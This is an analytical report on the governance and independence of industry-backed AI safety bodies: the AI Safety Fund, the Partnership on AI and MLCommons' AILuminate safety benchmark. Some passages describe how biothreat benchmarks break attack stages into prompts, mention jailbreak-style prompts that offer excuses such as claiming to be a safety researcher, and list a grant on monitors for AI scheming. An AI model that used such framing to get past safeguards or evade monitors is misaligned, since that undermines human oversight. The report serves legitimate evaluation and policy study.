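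Meridian opened the second round to anyone eligible. On 18 November 2024 it issued two calls, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP: Biosecurity AI Research* (2024) and *RFP: Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024). The first covered research that included how to remove hazardous knowledge from models and how to make openly released models resistant to tampering. The second covered realistic tests of AI hacking and studies comparing people who work with and without AI. A month later, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP: AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) added the oversight of agents, unexpected agent behaviour and ways to authenticate synthetic media. Projects could last a year at most and cost up to $600,000, or $500,000 under the December call.

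The founders were already interested in several of these subjects. The calls' reading lists include work from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the founders had named scalable oversight as a research field when they launched the Forum. Still, Meridian's calls covered more subjects than the Forum's publications, which include no title on loss of control.

All three calls stated that the fund was "independent of its funders" and that critical views of those funders would not rule out a proposal. Applicants also had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy. These terms would protect a known critic of OpenAI who wanted to test a model, but would help someone who wanted to investigate OpenAI itself less, because the calls were for technical research on AI systems.

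### Two benchmarks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that grantees had completed by early 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions combine text with images such as micrographs, and measure how well a model can help someone work out what went wrong in a virus experiment. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the questions.

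Developers have used the test to compare their models with others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the questions that need no images. It describes the full test as having 279 questions, 172 of which need images, so SecureBio may have withdrawn or held back some of the original 322. Beam's developers count it among the highest-performing models on the virology knowledge that the test measures.

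A high score warns of possible misuse, but it is also evidence of a capable model, so a developer may be happy to publish one. The Forum was willing to publicize the test. Its executive director cited it in his annual letter as an example of the research the fund had supported, and the annual report links to a Time magazine article about it. A bad result could still be a problem for a developer if it led to added safeguards or a delayed release. Such a decision is hard to attribute to one benchmark, because developers run several biological tests before making it.

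The second benchmark deals with bacteria. Nemesys Insights, a research company, developed about 1,000 prompts for it. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, explain that they wanted to correct three faults in earlier tests:

- Earlier tests used large sets of unconnected questions. A model might fail 75 percent of them and still be dangerous, if the 25 percent it answered together gave fairly complete instructions for one task.
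- They paid too little attention to differences between attackers. A state with its own laboratories needs different help from a small group of extremists with little training.
- They concentrated on biology, although an attacker also has to choose a target and avoid detection.

Nemesys therefore began by dividing the stages of an attack into smaller tasks. It listed the questions an attacker might ask during each one and turned them into prompts. An evaluator can add up the results for each stage to see where a model would help an attacker most. The benchmark also measures uplift, meaning how much more the model helps than existing sources such as a search engine. A model that accurately repeats easily found information would give little uplift.

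In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran the prompts through one model, had people evaluate its answers and analysed the risk. They concluded that the benchmark was a viable way to assess a model quickly and find the main sources of risk. In the abstract, they describe the model only as "a sample frontier AI model" and name no company, so the result is not an adverse finding against one.

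Ackerman and colleagues mention earlier experiments of their own in which frontier models gave large amounts of operational help in a biological threat scenario. They could not describe those experiments or attribute them to anyone, because of non-disclosure and security concerns. They do not say who required the non-disclosure, and there are good reasons to keep such details from attackers. But these restrictions can also keep a finding that might embarrass a developer out of public view, even when the researchers are independent and the funder doesn't interfere.

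Neither benchmark has led to a public dispute with a funder. The virology test comes closer to producing an adverse finding, because anyone with access to the questions can publish a named model's score. The bacterial benchmark was still awaiting a hazard review before wider release when the Forum issued its 2025 report.

### The Forum takes over

On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would close, citing a shrinking supply of new work and the poor funding environment for American non-profits. The Forum dates the announcement to June, and the institute's *About Meridian* dates the closure to July. Nothing suggests that the founders pushed Meridian out over a grant they disliked. This makes the change of manager more useful as a comparison, because a quarrel over research would have affected both the choice of manager and the grants that followed.

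Meridian said it was exploring whether other organisations could take on some of its projects, and the AI Safety Fund went to the Forum. A surviving online copy of the fund's website gives two reasons for the transfer: the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to align research spending with emerging safety priorities. About six months earlier, the fund had been telling applicants that it was independent of those developers.

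The fund benefits from being close to the member companies, because the Forum knows what their safety teams need and can put researchers in touch with them. But the fund's manager now answers to those companies through the Forum's board. The Frontier Model Forum's current page, *AI Safety Fund*, mentions no advisory committee or procedure for choosing projects. Meridian's committee included outsiders as well as company experts, and Meridian did not depend on the companies' membership fees.

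Developers can also pay for research without managing the grants. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a £27 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft is another supporter. The fund received more than 800 applications in its first round and chose 60 grantees. A government institute may have its own reasons to favour some subjects, but the fund shows that Meridian and the Forum were not the only possible grant managers in 2025.

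### The second round

In November 2025 the Frontier Model Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000 each, compared with $333,000 in the first round. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the projects, and the table groups them by subject as far as their titles allow.

| Subject | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | California Institute of Technology | Detecting protein-mimetic biological threats |
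| Biology | Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks |
| Biology | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experiments designed by AI |
| Biology | SecureBio | Testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | Comparing people's performance with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | An "ICS" benchmark (probably industrial control systems) and a study of human uplift |
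| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Risks from agents that operate computers |
| Control of agents | Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming that work without access to a model's internals |
| Control of agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents |
| Control of agents | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of agents |
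| General | FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |

The subjects did not narrow between the rounds. Seven of the 11 projects probably concern biological or cyber threats, which are the Forum's priorities, but the first round already concentrated on biology and other dangerous capabilities. The three projects on controlling agents go beyond what the Forum has published. The Forum could have rejected Apollo's proposal if it had wanted to avoid funding research on scheming. The annual report also mentions synthetic content as a subject of the round, although none of the titles clearly deals with it.

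The Forum was not solely responsible for this list. Meridian wrote the calls, and all the proposals were due by the end of January 2025, more than three months before Meridian announced its closure. The Forum reported that the winners were chosen from over 100 proposals in a rigorous review, but did not name the reviewers. Meridian may have finished most of the selection before it left, or the Forum may have started again.

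The second round is therefore a poor test of how the Forum manages the fund, since Meridian set the subjects and attracted the applicants. Even a sharp difference between the rounds would have been hard to interpret, because recipients in the first round were invited, while those in the second had to compete. The two rounds give no evidence that the Forum steered the research towards its members' interests, but they are also little guide to what it will do when it chooses the subjects itself.

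The fund may have little money left to award. Its two rounds total a little over $9.2 million, but according to the executive director's letter in the annual report, the Forum allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. The larger figure may include administrative costs or money set aside for projects that the Forum has not announced. If the fund's total is $12 million and more than $10 million has been allocated, less than $2 million remains, enough for about four grants of the second round's average size. As of August 2026, the Forum's page on the fund listed only two rounds.

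The Forum plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". This may be a sensible way to use a small sum, but in April 2024 the fund had promised future open calls across three broad areas: identifying risks, evaluating ways to address them and putting safeguards in place. An open call lets researchers propose problems that the manager had not thought of. If the Forum instead defines the bottlenecks and looks for someone to work on them, its members will have more say over what is studied, even if they never interfere with the findings.

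A laboratory study that the Forum announced in June 2025 is a better guide to its own preferences. The Forum is funding it with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. The researchers planned to give one group of novices a leading AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they completed a set laboratory procedure. Although the subject is a safe choice for the Forum, the result could harm its members by showing that their products help untrained people do dangerous work. The Forum nevertheless agreed to let independent biosafety and national security experts review the findings and decide whether and when to release them.

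## The Partnership on AI

Several companies in the Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists entirely of members' employees, had earlier founded a body with a different board structure. On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would study the social effects of AI and recommend good practice. Companies and outsiders would have equal numbers of seats on its board, according to the founding statement, which AmCham Norway reproduced. The Partnership's co-chair, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, promised a "fiercely independent" organisation in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

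Apple joined as another founding member early in 2017, and nearly two dozen companies and non-profits followed that May, as Roman reported in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017). By 2023 the Partnership had 119 members, which it calls partners. The Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists 74 from civil society (mostly charities, campaign groups and research institutes), 26 from universities and 19 from industry. Partners from outside industry outnumber companies by about five to one, but they hold only half the board seats, and the board must approve every new partner.

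### An equal board

The Partnership's bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. Google and DeepMind share a seat, so the first board had six company directors and six outsiders. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide a particular project's conclusions, even when its recommendations conflict with the founders' profits.

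The rule about projects may protect staff more than the equal split does. In the example of the five companies, staff had the most influence when members could not rewrite the staff's draft. The equal split affects strategy. If a decision needs a majority, company directors who vote together can block a new programme, but they need at least one outsider's vote to start one. The outsiders are in the same position.

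The board has not always been equal in practice. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a collection of the Partnership's tax filings, lists six outside directors for 2017, including Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, a non-profit at the time. For 2018 it lists six directors from the founding companies and only three outsiders, not counting a treasurer and a secretary. The 2019 filing lists two new outsiders, so the Partnership was probably filling vacancies, but in the meantime the companies seem to have had a two-to-one majority.

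By 2023 OpenAI had become a major commercial developer, but the Partnership still listed it under civil society, which makes the balance of the board harder to judge. The 14 directors named in the 2023 annual report divide seven to seven between companies and non-profits if OpenAI counts as a non-profit, and eight to six in the companies' favor if it counts as a company. A later list of 18 directors, in the Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, divides equally only if OpenAI counts as a company.

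The Partnership's tax returns are a poor guide to whether its directors are independent of member companies. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers 2020, the Partnership counted all ten voting directors as independent, although employees of Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft served on the board that year. The tax definition of independence mainly concerns payments from the Partnership, so an employee of a member company can meet it.

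Jatin Aythora of the BBC succeeded Jerremy Holland of Apple as chair in 2026, according to the Partnership on AI. Aythora appears to be the first chair from outside the founding companies. One of his two vice-chairs is from the bank Capital One and the other is the researcher Nicol Turner Lee, so none of the three works for a developer of frontier models.

### Where the money comes from

The founders pledged several years of support without disclosing the amount. The Partnership received more than it could yet spend and had a large reserve by the end of 2018. The table gives ProPublica's figures in millions of dollars.

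| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

From 2019 to 2023 the Partnership spent $7.3 million more than it received, which used up over half of its reserve. At the start of 2019 the reserve could have paid for nearly two years of work without new income, so the Partnership could have risked displeasing a donor. By the end of 2024 the reserve covered about ten months.

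The Partnership accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, so that a company cannot fund a project it likes and withhold money from one it dislikes. This is a useful protection, but a company can still reduce its contribution the following year. The Partnership also relies on a fairly small number of large donors. It received $33.3 million in gifts between 2020 and 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). At least $15 million of this came from donors who each gave more than about $700,000 over the five years. The public return omits their names, and some may be foundations.

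The Partnership on AI's annual reports give the split between company and foundation funding for only two years. Companies provided 80 percent of income in 2024 and foundations 14 percent, according to the *2024 Annual Report* (2025). For 2025, the *Annual report 2025* (2026) puts the companies' share at 53 percent and the foundations' at 47 percent. The 2024 figures may be wrong, because the spending chart beside them has the same three percentages, and someone may have copied one chart's labels onto the other. If the 2024 figures are right, the foundations' share more than tripled in a year.

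The Partnership's agenda changed much less than its funding. In 2024 it worked on AI-generated media, labour, openly released models, government policy and the use of AI by philanthropic organisations. It started its steering committee on philanthropy that year, when companies still provided most of its money. Work on media, labour and policy continued in 2025. The Partnership also published a report on AI in large businesses, which was most useful to companies, and another that argued for giving workers a part in decisions about transparency. It opened an area of work on AI and human connection that year, and on 8 October 2026 it welcomed eight new partners concerned with mental health and well-being. These additions may reflect the foundations' interests, but one year of mixed funding is too short to tell, since many projects began under the earlier mix.

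The Partnership changed more clearly in its dealings with governments. Its founders said it did not intend to lobby, but by 2020 it had urged governments to create special visas for AI researchers, which would have helped its corporate members recruit. In 2025 it advertised its part in shaping the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, after about a year as a member. It had joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It also said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

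Access Now also objected to what the Partnership published. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership's work would never support one. The partners disagreed too widely to back a ban. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) notes that Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while three other partners, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported bans. The Partnership had published an educational guide to the technology but taken no position on its use.

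Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. It decided case by case which questions to take a stand on, according to where it could have most effect. As evidence of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection competition. She also said that work on fairness had influenced how some companies handled it internally, but declined to name them.

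Her reply did little to answer the complaint about influence. Joining a competition to detect deepfakes demands little of a large company, and outsiders could not check whether an unnamed company had changed its mind. She had a better answer to the complaint about facial recognition. An organisation that includes both companies selling a technology and people who want to ban it will probably not agree to a ban, and its non-profit partners would presumably have resisted an endorsement just as strongly. But when neither side can win, the organisation takes no position, which suited the companies already selling the technology.

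Access Now's departure had no visible effect on the Partnership's income or policy. Only companies must pay an annual contribution to be members, so when a campaign group leaves, the Partnership loses the group's reputation and expertise but no dues. The Partnership grew from a little over 100 partners in 2020 to 128 in 2024, and its civil society membership grew too. But Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which were among its most demanding civil society partners in 2020, are missing from the 2023 list. Their reasons are not public. The ACLU stayed and has a director on the board.

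Corporate membership has also changed. Inflection AI, McKinsey and Samsung were on the 2023 list of partners but not the 2024 list. Contributions still rose from $5.9 million to $8.4 million between those years, so the Partnership evidently did not need them. The 2025 report still listed all the founding companies as partners. Anthropic is not on the 2023, 2024 or 2025 lists, so one of the leading developers receives the Partnership's recommendations only as a non-member.

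### Whose interests its work served

In 2019 the Partnership published a report on the algorithms that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. The report opposed using them in decisions before trial, as VentureBeat notes. This firm position went against the interests of those who sold or relied on the algorithms, but it did little harm to the founders, because none of them depended on selling software to criminal courts.

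Facial recognition also helps the authorities decide whom to detain or watch, and civil liberties groups objected to it too. Yet the Partnership took no position on facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft sold, after taking one on a technology that mattered little to its founders. Lyons also told VentureBeat that the Partnership had produced no research on how AI helps technology companies concentrate power, although it had begun an initiative on sharing AI's economic benefits. These two cases do not prove that directors interfered, since staff may have avoided such disputes on their own.

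The Partnership took up the safety of the most capable models in 2023. It held a workshop in April, formed a working group in July and published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October. The guidance covers how to develop and release foundation models, large models that other products build on. Its advice depends on the type of model and how it is released. More than 50 organisations, including developers, helped develop the guidance, but the Partnership does not say who wrote which parts. Three years earlier, VentureBeat had found that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members contributed to its policy papers.

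Joelle Pineau, a Meta executive and vice-chair of the Partnership's board, praised the guidance as one of the most comprehensive frameworks for building and releasing models "through an open approach". Meta was releasing models openly at the time, so careful advice on how to do this served it better than advice against it. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who joined the board in 2024, also praised the guidance. The guidance may be a good compromise between a developer and a civil liberties lawyer, but it probably requires little that either would refuse.

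Adoption of the guidance is difficult to trace. The Partnership counted more than ten endorsements and three citations by partners, but did not name the three. That is few for a body with 119 partners, although the guidance was only about two months old at the end of the year. In 2024 the Partnership worked with GitHub, a software platform owned by Microsoft, to gather more than 50 people to discuss safeguards for openly released models. This extended the advice but did not commit any developer to follow it.

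The Partnership looked more closely at developers' practices in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 progress report on how developers record the effects of their models after release. Such records are part of assurance, the evidence that lets outsiders check whether a system is as safe as its developer claims. The Partnership says the report covers implementation, challenges and recommendations, and notes that NIST, the American standards agency, cited it in a report of its own. The report serves outsiders more than the general guidance did, because a developer that keeps poor records is harder to hold to account. However, a list of shared challenges is easier on each company than a comparison between them would be.

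AI agents are a newer concern. When Google DeepMind and IBM replaced their directors, the Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, named agents as one reason it needed the new directors' expertise, according to the Partnership on AI. Christina Colclough, who works on labour rights, became a director the same day, so the advice did not come only from developers.

### Does a mixed board lose influence?

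One explanation for this record is that a mixed board gains independence by giving up influence. Members don't have to follow the Partnership's recommendations, so companies have little reason to prevent it from making them, and outsiders can speak freely. Access Now's letter supports the part about influence.

The Partnership did not call for a ban on facial recognition, even though no member would have had to obey one, and this is a problem for the claim that it is independent. A recommendation can hurt a company without binding it, because campaigners and legislators will quote it, and it is especially awkward when it comes from a body the company helped found. Companies therefore have less reason to object to recommendations that the Partnership cannot enforce, but they still have some.

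There is also evidence that the Partnership has had some influence. The strongest evidence concerns data enrichment workers, who label and check the data that developers use to train AI. According to the Partnership on AI's *Annual report 2022* (2023), it worked with DeepMind to put its recommendations on sourcing such work into practice, and DeepMind improved its procedures as a result. A DeepMind manager confirmed that her team had consulted the Partnership's paper. OpenAI later committed to the same guidelines for its work on GPT-4. Meta's researchers cited the Partnership's advice on responsible publication as a key source when they released OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022.

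Its framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or altered, went further by requiring supporters to provide a case study of how they applied it. The Partnership launched the framework in February 2023 with ten supporters and had 18 by the end of the year, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. It published 16 case studies in 2024 and a final three, one of them from Google, in 2025. It then used them to recommend policies on how to tell audiences that AI had changed what they were seeing. Requiring a public case study asks more of a company than an endorsement does, but it is weaker than an inspection because each company can present its own conduct in a favourable light.

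Most of this evidence comes from the Partnership's annual reports, which it also uses to attract donors. The companies chose to take part, and Meta had its own reasons to publish its model openly. Even so, the examples show that a body without enforcement powers can change what a company does when its advice is specific, affordable and useful to a team inside the company. Such a body may also influence companies through governments, which can turn its advice into an obligation. The 2024 report lists NIST, the Department of Labor and three other American agencies and departments that cited the Partnership's work.

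Companies can also limit a mixed body's influence by taking important subjects elsewhere. Google and Microsoft helped found both the Partnership and the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon, Meta and OpenAI also belonged to both. Google and Microsoft announced the Forum in the same month that the Partnership formed its working group on foundation models. The Partnership already had staff, money and a safety programme, but these companies put their new work on frontier models in the Forum, where outsiders had no vote. They had at least one good reason, because they could hardly discuss undisclosed security flaws among 119 organisations.

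### The four tests

The Partnership does better than the Forum at taking up new subjects. It worked on the treatment of data workers before DeepMind had adopted satisfactory practices, and its opposition to pretrial algorithms did not simply repeat a founder's policy. Its record on facial recognition and concentrated power shows the limits of this freedom in 2020. The equal board probably helped bring in subjects that companies would not have chosen, but the companies' business still seems to have restricted what the Partnership would say.

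The Partnership is not known to have made a finding against any member. Its report on courts opposed a use of AI, but this did not obviously harm any founder's interests, and the synthetic media cases are largely companies' accounts of themselves.

DeepMind's change in data sourcing is the strongest evidence that the Partnership has changed a member's conduct. Treating workers better usually costs money, though neither DeepMind nor the Partnership has published a figure. But DeepMind volunteered for the work, so the case shows influence over a willing member. The Partnership has no comparable success with a company that resisted.

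The Partnership's survival is harder to judge. It had no policy on facial recognition and did not adopt one after Access Now left, but Access Now was neither a founder nor a source of dues. The Partnership has also outlasted several corporate members and five years of deficits. No founding company has publicly objected to one of its publications or left over one, so the equal board has not yet faced the kind of dispute where it would matter most.

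## Shared tests and specifications: MLCommons and the Appia Foundation

In December 2024 MLCommons, an industry association that writes benchmarks for AI, published safety grades for 15 named chatbots, something neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Partnership on AI has done. The chatbots included products of Google and Meta, whose employees sit on the MLCommons board. MLCommons wants buyers to use the grades when they choose a product, so a low grade could reduce a company's sales. It has a conflict of interest because it grades its own members, and whether anyone should trust the grades depends on how much say those members have over the test.

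### Who runs MLCommons

Peter Mattson, an engineer at Google, founded MLCommons in 2020. It grew out of MLPerf, a community that had been measuring how fast computers run AI since 2018. Like the Forum, it is a 501(c)(6) non-profit that depends on its members' dues. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists dues of $90,000 a year, plus $90,000 on joining, for companies with at least 500 employees, although MLCommons had announced an increase for June 2025. Smaller companies pay $18,000 a year, plus $18,000 on joining. Companies and academics can vote, and academics pay nothing. Charities and government bodies, except the smallest, pay much the same as companies but have no vote.

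Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) write in *AILuminate*, their paper on the safety benchmark, that the board is supposed to balance academia, small companies and large ones. But of the ten directors listed in MLCommons' *Leadership*, eight work for companies, one for Harvard and one for MLCommons itself. Four of the eight come from the chip companies Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and Graphcore, which is natural for a body that began with speed tests. Google and Meta have one director each. OpenAI and Anthropic have none, and Microsoft has only an adviser to the board.

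MLCommons formed a working group on AI safety in October 2023 (Kanter, *Forming an AI Safety Working Group at MLC*, 2023). Mattson became its chair in the April 2024 elections (Kanter, *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*, 2024) and now shares the job with Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology. Mattson, a Google employee, is also president and a director of MLCommons, which grades Google's models.

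Anyone may join the working group for free, and it meets for half an hour every Monday. The group chooses the hazards and makes other design decisions by consensus, while MLCommons' contractors handle most business and infrastructure decisions. A charity that cannot vote in MLCommons can therefore still argue about what the benchmark should cover. In an article about international standards, MLCommons quotes the saying that "standards are made by those in the room", but unpaid volunteers have less time to take part than engineers whose employers pay them to attend.

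### How AILuminate tests a chatbot

The working group's first benchmark, version 0.5, was a trial. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the benchmark's developers found problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on those problems for the next version, AILuminate.

AILuminate covers 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, since a product for adults may allow material that is unsuitable for children.

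Three suppliers wrote the prompts, of which 24,000 are in English. Half of these are for practice and half for the official test, and each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard. MLCommons has published a tenth of the practice prompts and keeps the official ones secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass. Some prompts imitate a person who directly asks for something harmful. Others imitate someone who knows a little about safeguards and offers an excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither kind imitates an expert who keeps adjusting the question until the model complies.

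Several language models then classify each answer as violating the standard or not. MLCommons uses more than one because a single evaluator might favour models from its own developer. It considered Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, among others, but keeps secret which models it chose and how it combines their classifications. The secrecy makes the test harder to cheat but also harder for outsiders to check. Human raters review only a small share of the answers.

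### From a violation rate to a grade

All grades except the highest are relative. MLCommons divides a chatbot's violation rate by a reference rate. To set that reference, it takes the two safest models on the benchmark that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their scores.

For example, a chatbot that gives 120 violating answers to the 1,000 prompts on violent crimes has a violation rate of 12 percent. In one MLCommons report on a graded system, the marks on the violent-crimes scale imply a reference rate of about 24.7 percent. The chatbot's rate is 0.49 times that, just under half, so its grade is Very Good. The marks in another MLCommons report imply a reference rate of 21.7 percent, which raises the ratio to 0.55 and lowers the grade to Good. The two reports may concern different languages or versions of the test.

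| Grade | Violating answers | Reference of 24.7 percent | Reference of 21.7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent of all answers | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.1 |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | Up to 12.4 | Up to 10.9 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 12.4 to 37.1 | 10.9 to 32.6 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 37.1 to 74.1 | 32.6 to 65.1 |
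| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 74.1 or more | 65.1 or more |

On the first scale, a chatbot could fail 35 percent of the prompts about violent crime and still be graded Good. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls that grade a competitive level of safety in one answer and the minimum acceptable level in another. Both descriptions depend on what small open models can currently do, which may be well short of what the public would accept.

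MLCommons designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this has much less effect on the grades, because the reference models' scores have the same bias. But dividing a chatbot's score by a reference model's does not remove the bias. The false flags move ratios closer to 1, which helps the worst chatbots most. Suppose the evaluator catches every real violation and also wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless answers. A reference model with a true violation rate of 4 percent then scores 8.8 percent. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 percent scores about 6 percent, so its ratio is 0.68 instead of 0.25 and its grade drops from Very Good to Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 16 percent scores 20.2 percent, so its ratio is 2.3 instead of 4 and its grade rises from Poor to Fair.

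An advantage of the relative scale is that grading can become stricter without a vote, so members who might resist the change can't veto it. When small open models become safer, the reference rate falls and everyone has to do better to keep the same grade.

### Where members' interests could enter

The list of hazards gives mixed evidence of developers' influence. It includes intellectual property and defamation, although developers are unlikely to welcome tests of whether their products infringe copyright. Other definitions are easy to satisfy. A chatbot that gives wrong medical, legal, financial or electoral advice still passes if it adds a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues describe the physical and non-physical hazards as a minimum for all providers and expect some providers to be stricter. A minimum standard is roughly what one would expect when competitors have to agree by consensus.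 The group also held no public comment period.

Developers had some say over which of their products MLCommons tested first. MLCommons chose the developers of greatest public interest, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and worked with them to pick one advanced model and one cheaper or more accessible model from each. Sponsors could also have their systems included. There is no sign that a sponsor could buy a better grade, but a company that helps choose the model can avoid its weakest one. In 2025 MLCommons announced a new policy on which systems it would test, and said it wanted to cover as many models on the market as possible.

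A developer can also find out its probable grade in private, because the online practice test uses the same secret evaluator as the official one. MLCommons says the practice results are a very close approximation. A company that does badly can improve its model before asking for an official test, which is good for safety, but it can also decide not to ask for one, and then the public doesn't learn how the model did.

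Outsiders cannot fill this gap because MLCommons' messaging guidelines prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. The rule stops companies from advertising flattering practice scores, and it blocks grades from badly run tests, which could mislead people. But it also bars a university researcher from reporting that a member's newest model did badly on the practice prompts. MLCommons could have allowed such reports if they were clearly marked as unofficial, as it already does for messages inside a company.

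MLCommons says its directors' legal duty to the organisation, its open process and its independent prompt suppliers protect against conflicts of interest. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat' the benchmark". The independent suppliers are a real protection, because a non-scoring member supervised the competition to choose them. The incentive argument is less persuasive, because a company that wants to sell a chatbot this year has a short-term incentive to cheat. MLCommons evidently knows this, as its rules discourage developers from tuning a model to refuse the tested topics, require them to advertise only the configuration it tested, and allow it to correct false claims publicly or ban a system permanently.

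Keeping the official prompts secret also depends partly on the companies. When MLCommons tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the prompts. MLCommons warns that anyone who records them may end up training a model on them, and it holds reserve prompts that it can swap in to detect this. Ghosh and colleagues also list ways the benchmark could fail and admit that they have not adopted every remedy. For instance, they did not search the web for copies of their prompts.

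### The grades

The launch results from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover only models from 2024 or earlier, so they are now of historical interest.

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Google's Gemma 2 9b; Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro; OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 8b; Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini; Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with output moderation |
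| Fair | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without it |
| Poor | OLMo 7b |

The grades did not match representation on the board. Anthropic, which had no director, received Very Good for both its models, while Meta, which had one, received only Good for both. A Google employee chaired the test's working group, yet Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was graded one level below Anthropic's models. These results are better evidence of neutrality than the Forum or the Partnership can offer, because they name companies and rank some above others.

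However, no large American developer was graded below Good. The only Poor grade went to OLMo, a non-profit's model that MLCommons included as a control because it was older and less optimised for safety. Mistral received the two Fair grades, but the same models were graded Good with output moderation, so Mistral could tell customers to switch it on. There is no public sign that any company objected to its grade, withdrew, or changed a product because of it. MLCommons has come close to an adverse finding, but it has not yet shown that it would publish a Poor grade for a company that funds it and could withstand the reaction.

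The reference model was probably made by one of the tested companies. Gemma 2 9b was graded Very Good, so it must have scored well above the reference. If MLCommons chose from the models in its published list, the reference score came from a small model made by Meta, Microsoft or Mistral. The company that made it was guaranteed at least one overall grade of Good.

MLCommons added a French safety test in February 2025. By that November, according to MLCommons, its suite also included a Chinese safety test and English jailbreak tests, but it listed public results only for the English and French safety tests. The jailbreak tests measure how well a whole system resists jailbreaks, whereas the Forum's scale rates individual jailbreaks. Public grades for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, if MLCommons has issued any, and grades for their predecessors don't help buyers choose between them.

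### What a single question cannot show

AILuminate addresses catastrophic risk mainly through prompts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. It checks whether an answer enables, encourages or endorses making such a weapon. Unlike the bacterial benchmark from the AI Safety Fund, it does not try to measure how much more a model would help a skilled attacker than other sources would. It includes hacking as one of many non-violent crimes. It does not test whether a model pursues hidden aims, escapes its controls or attacks computers on its own initiative.

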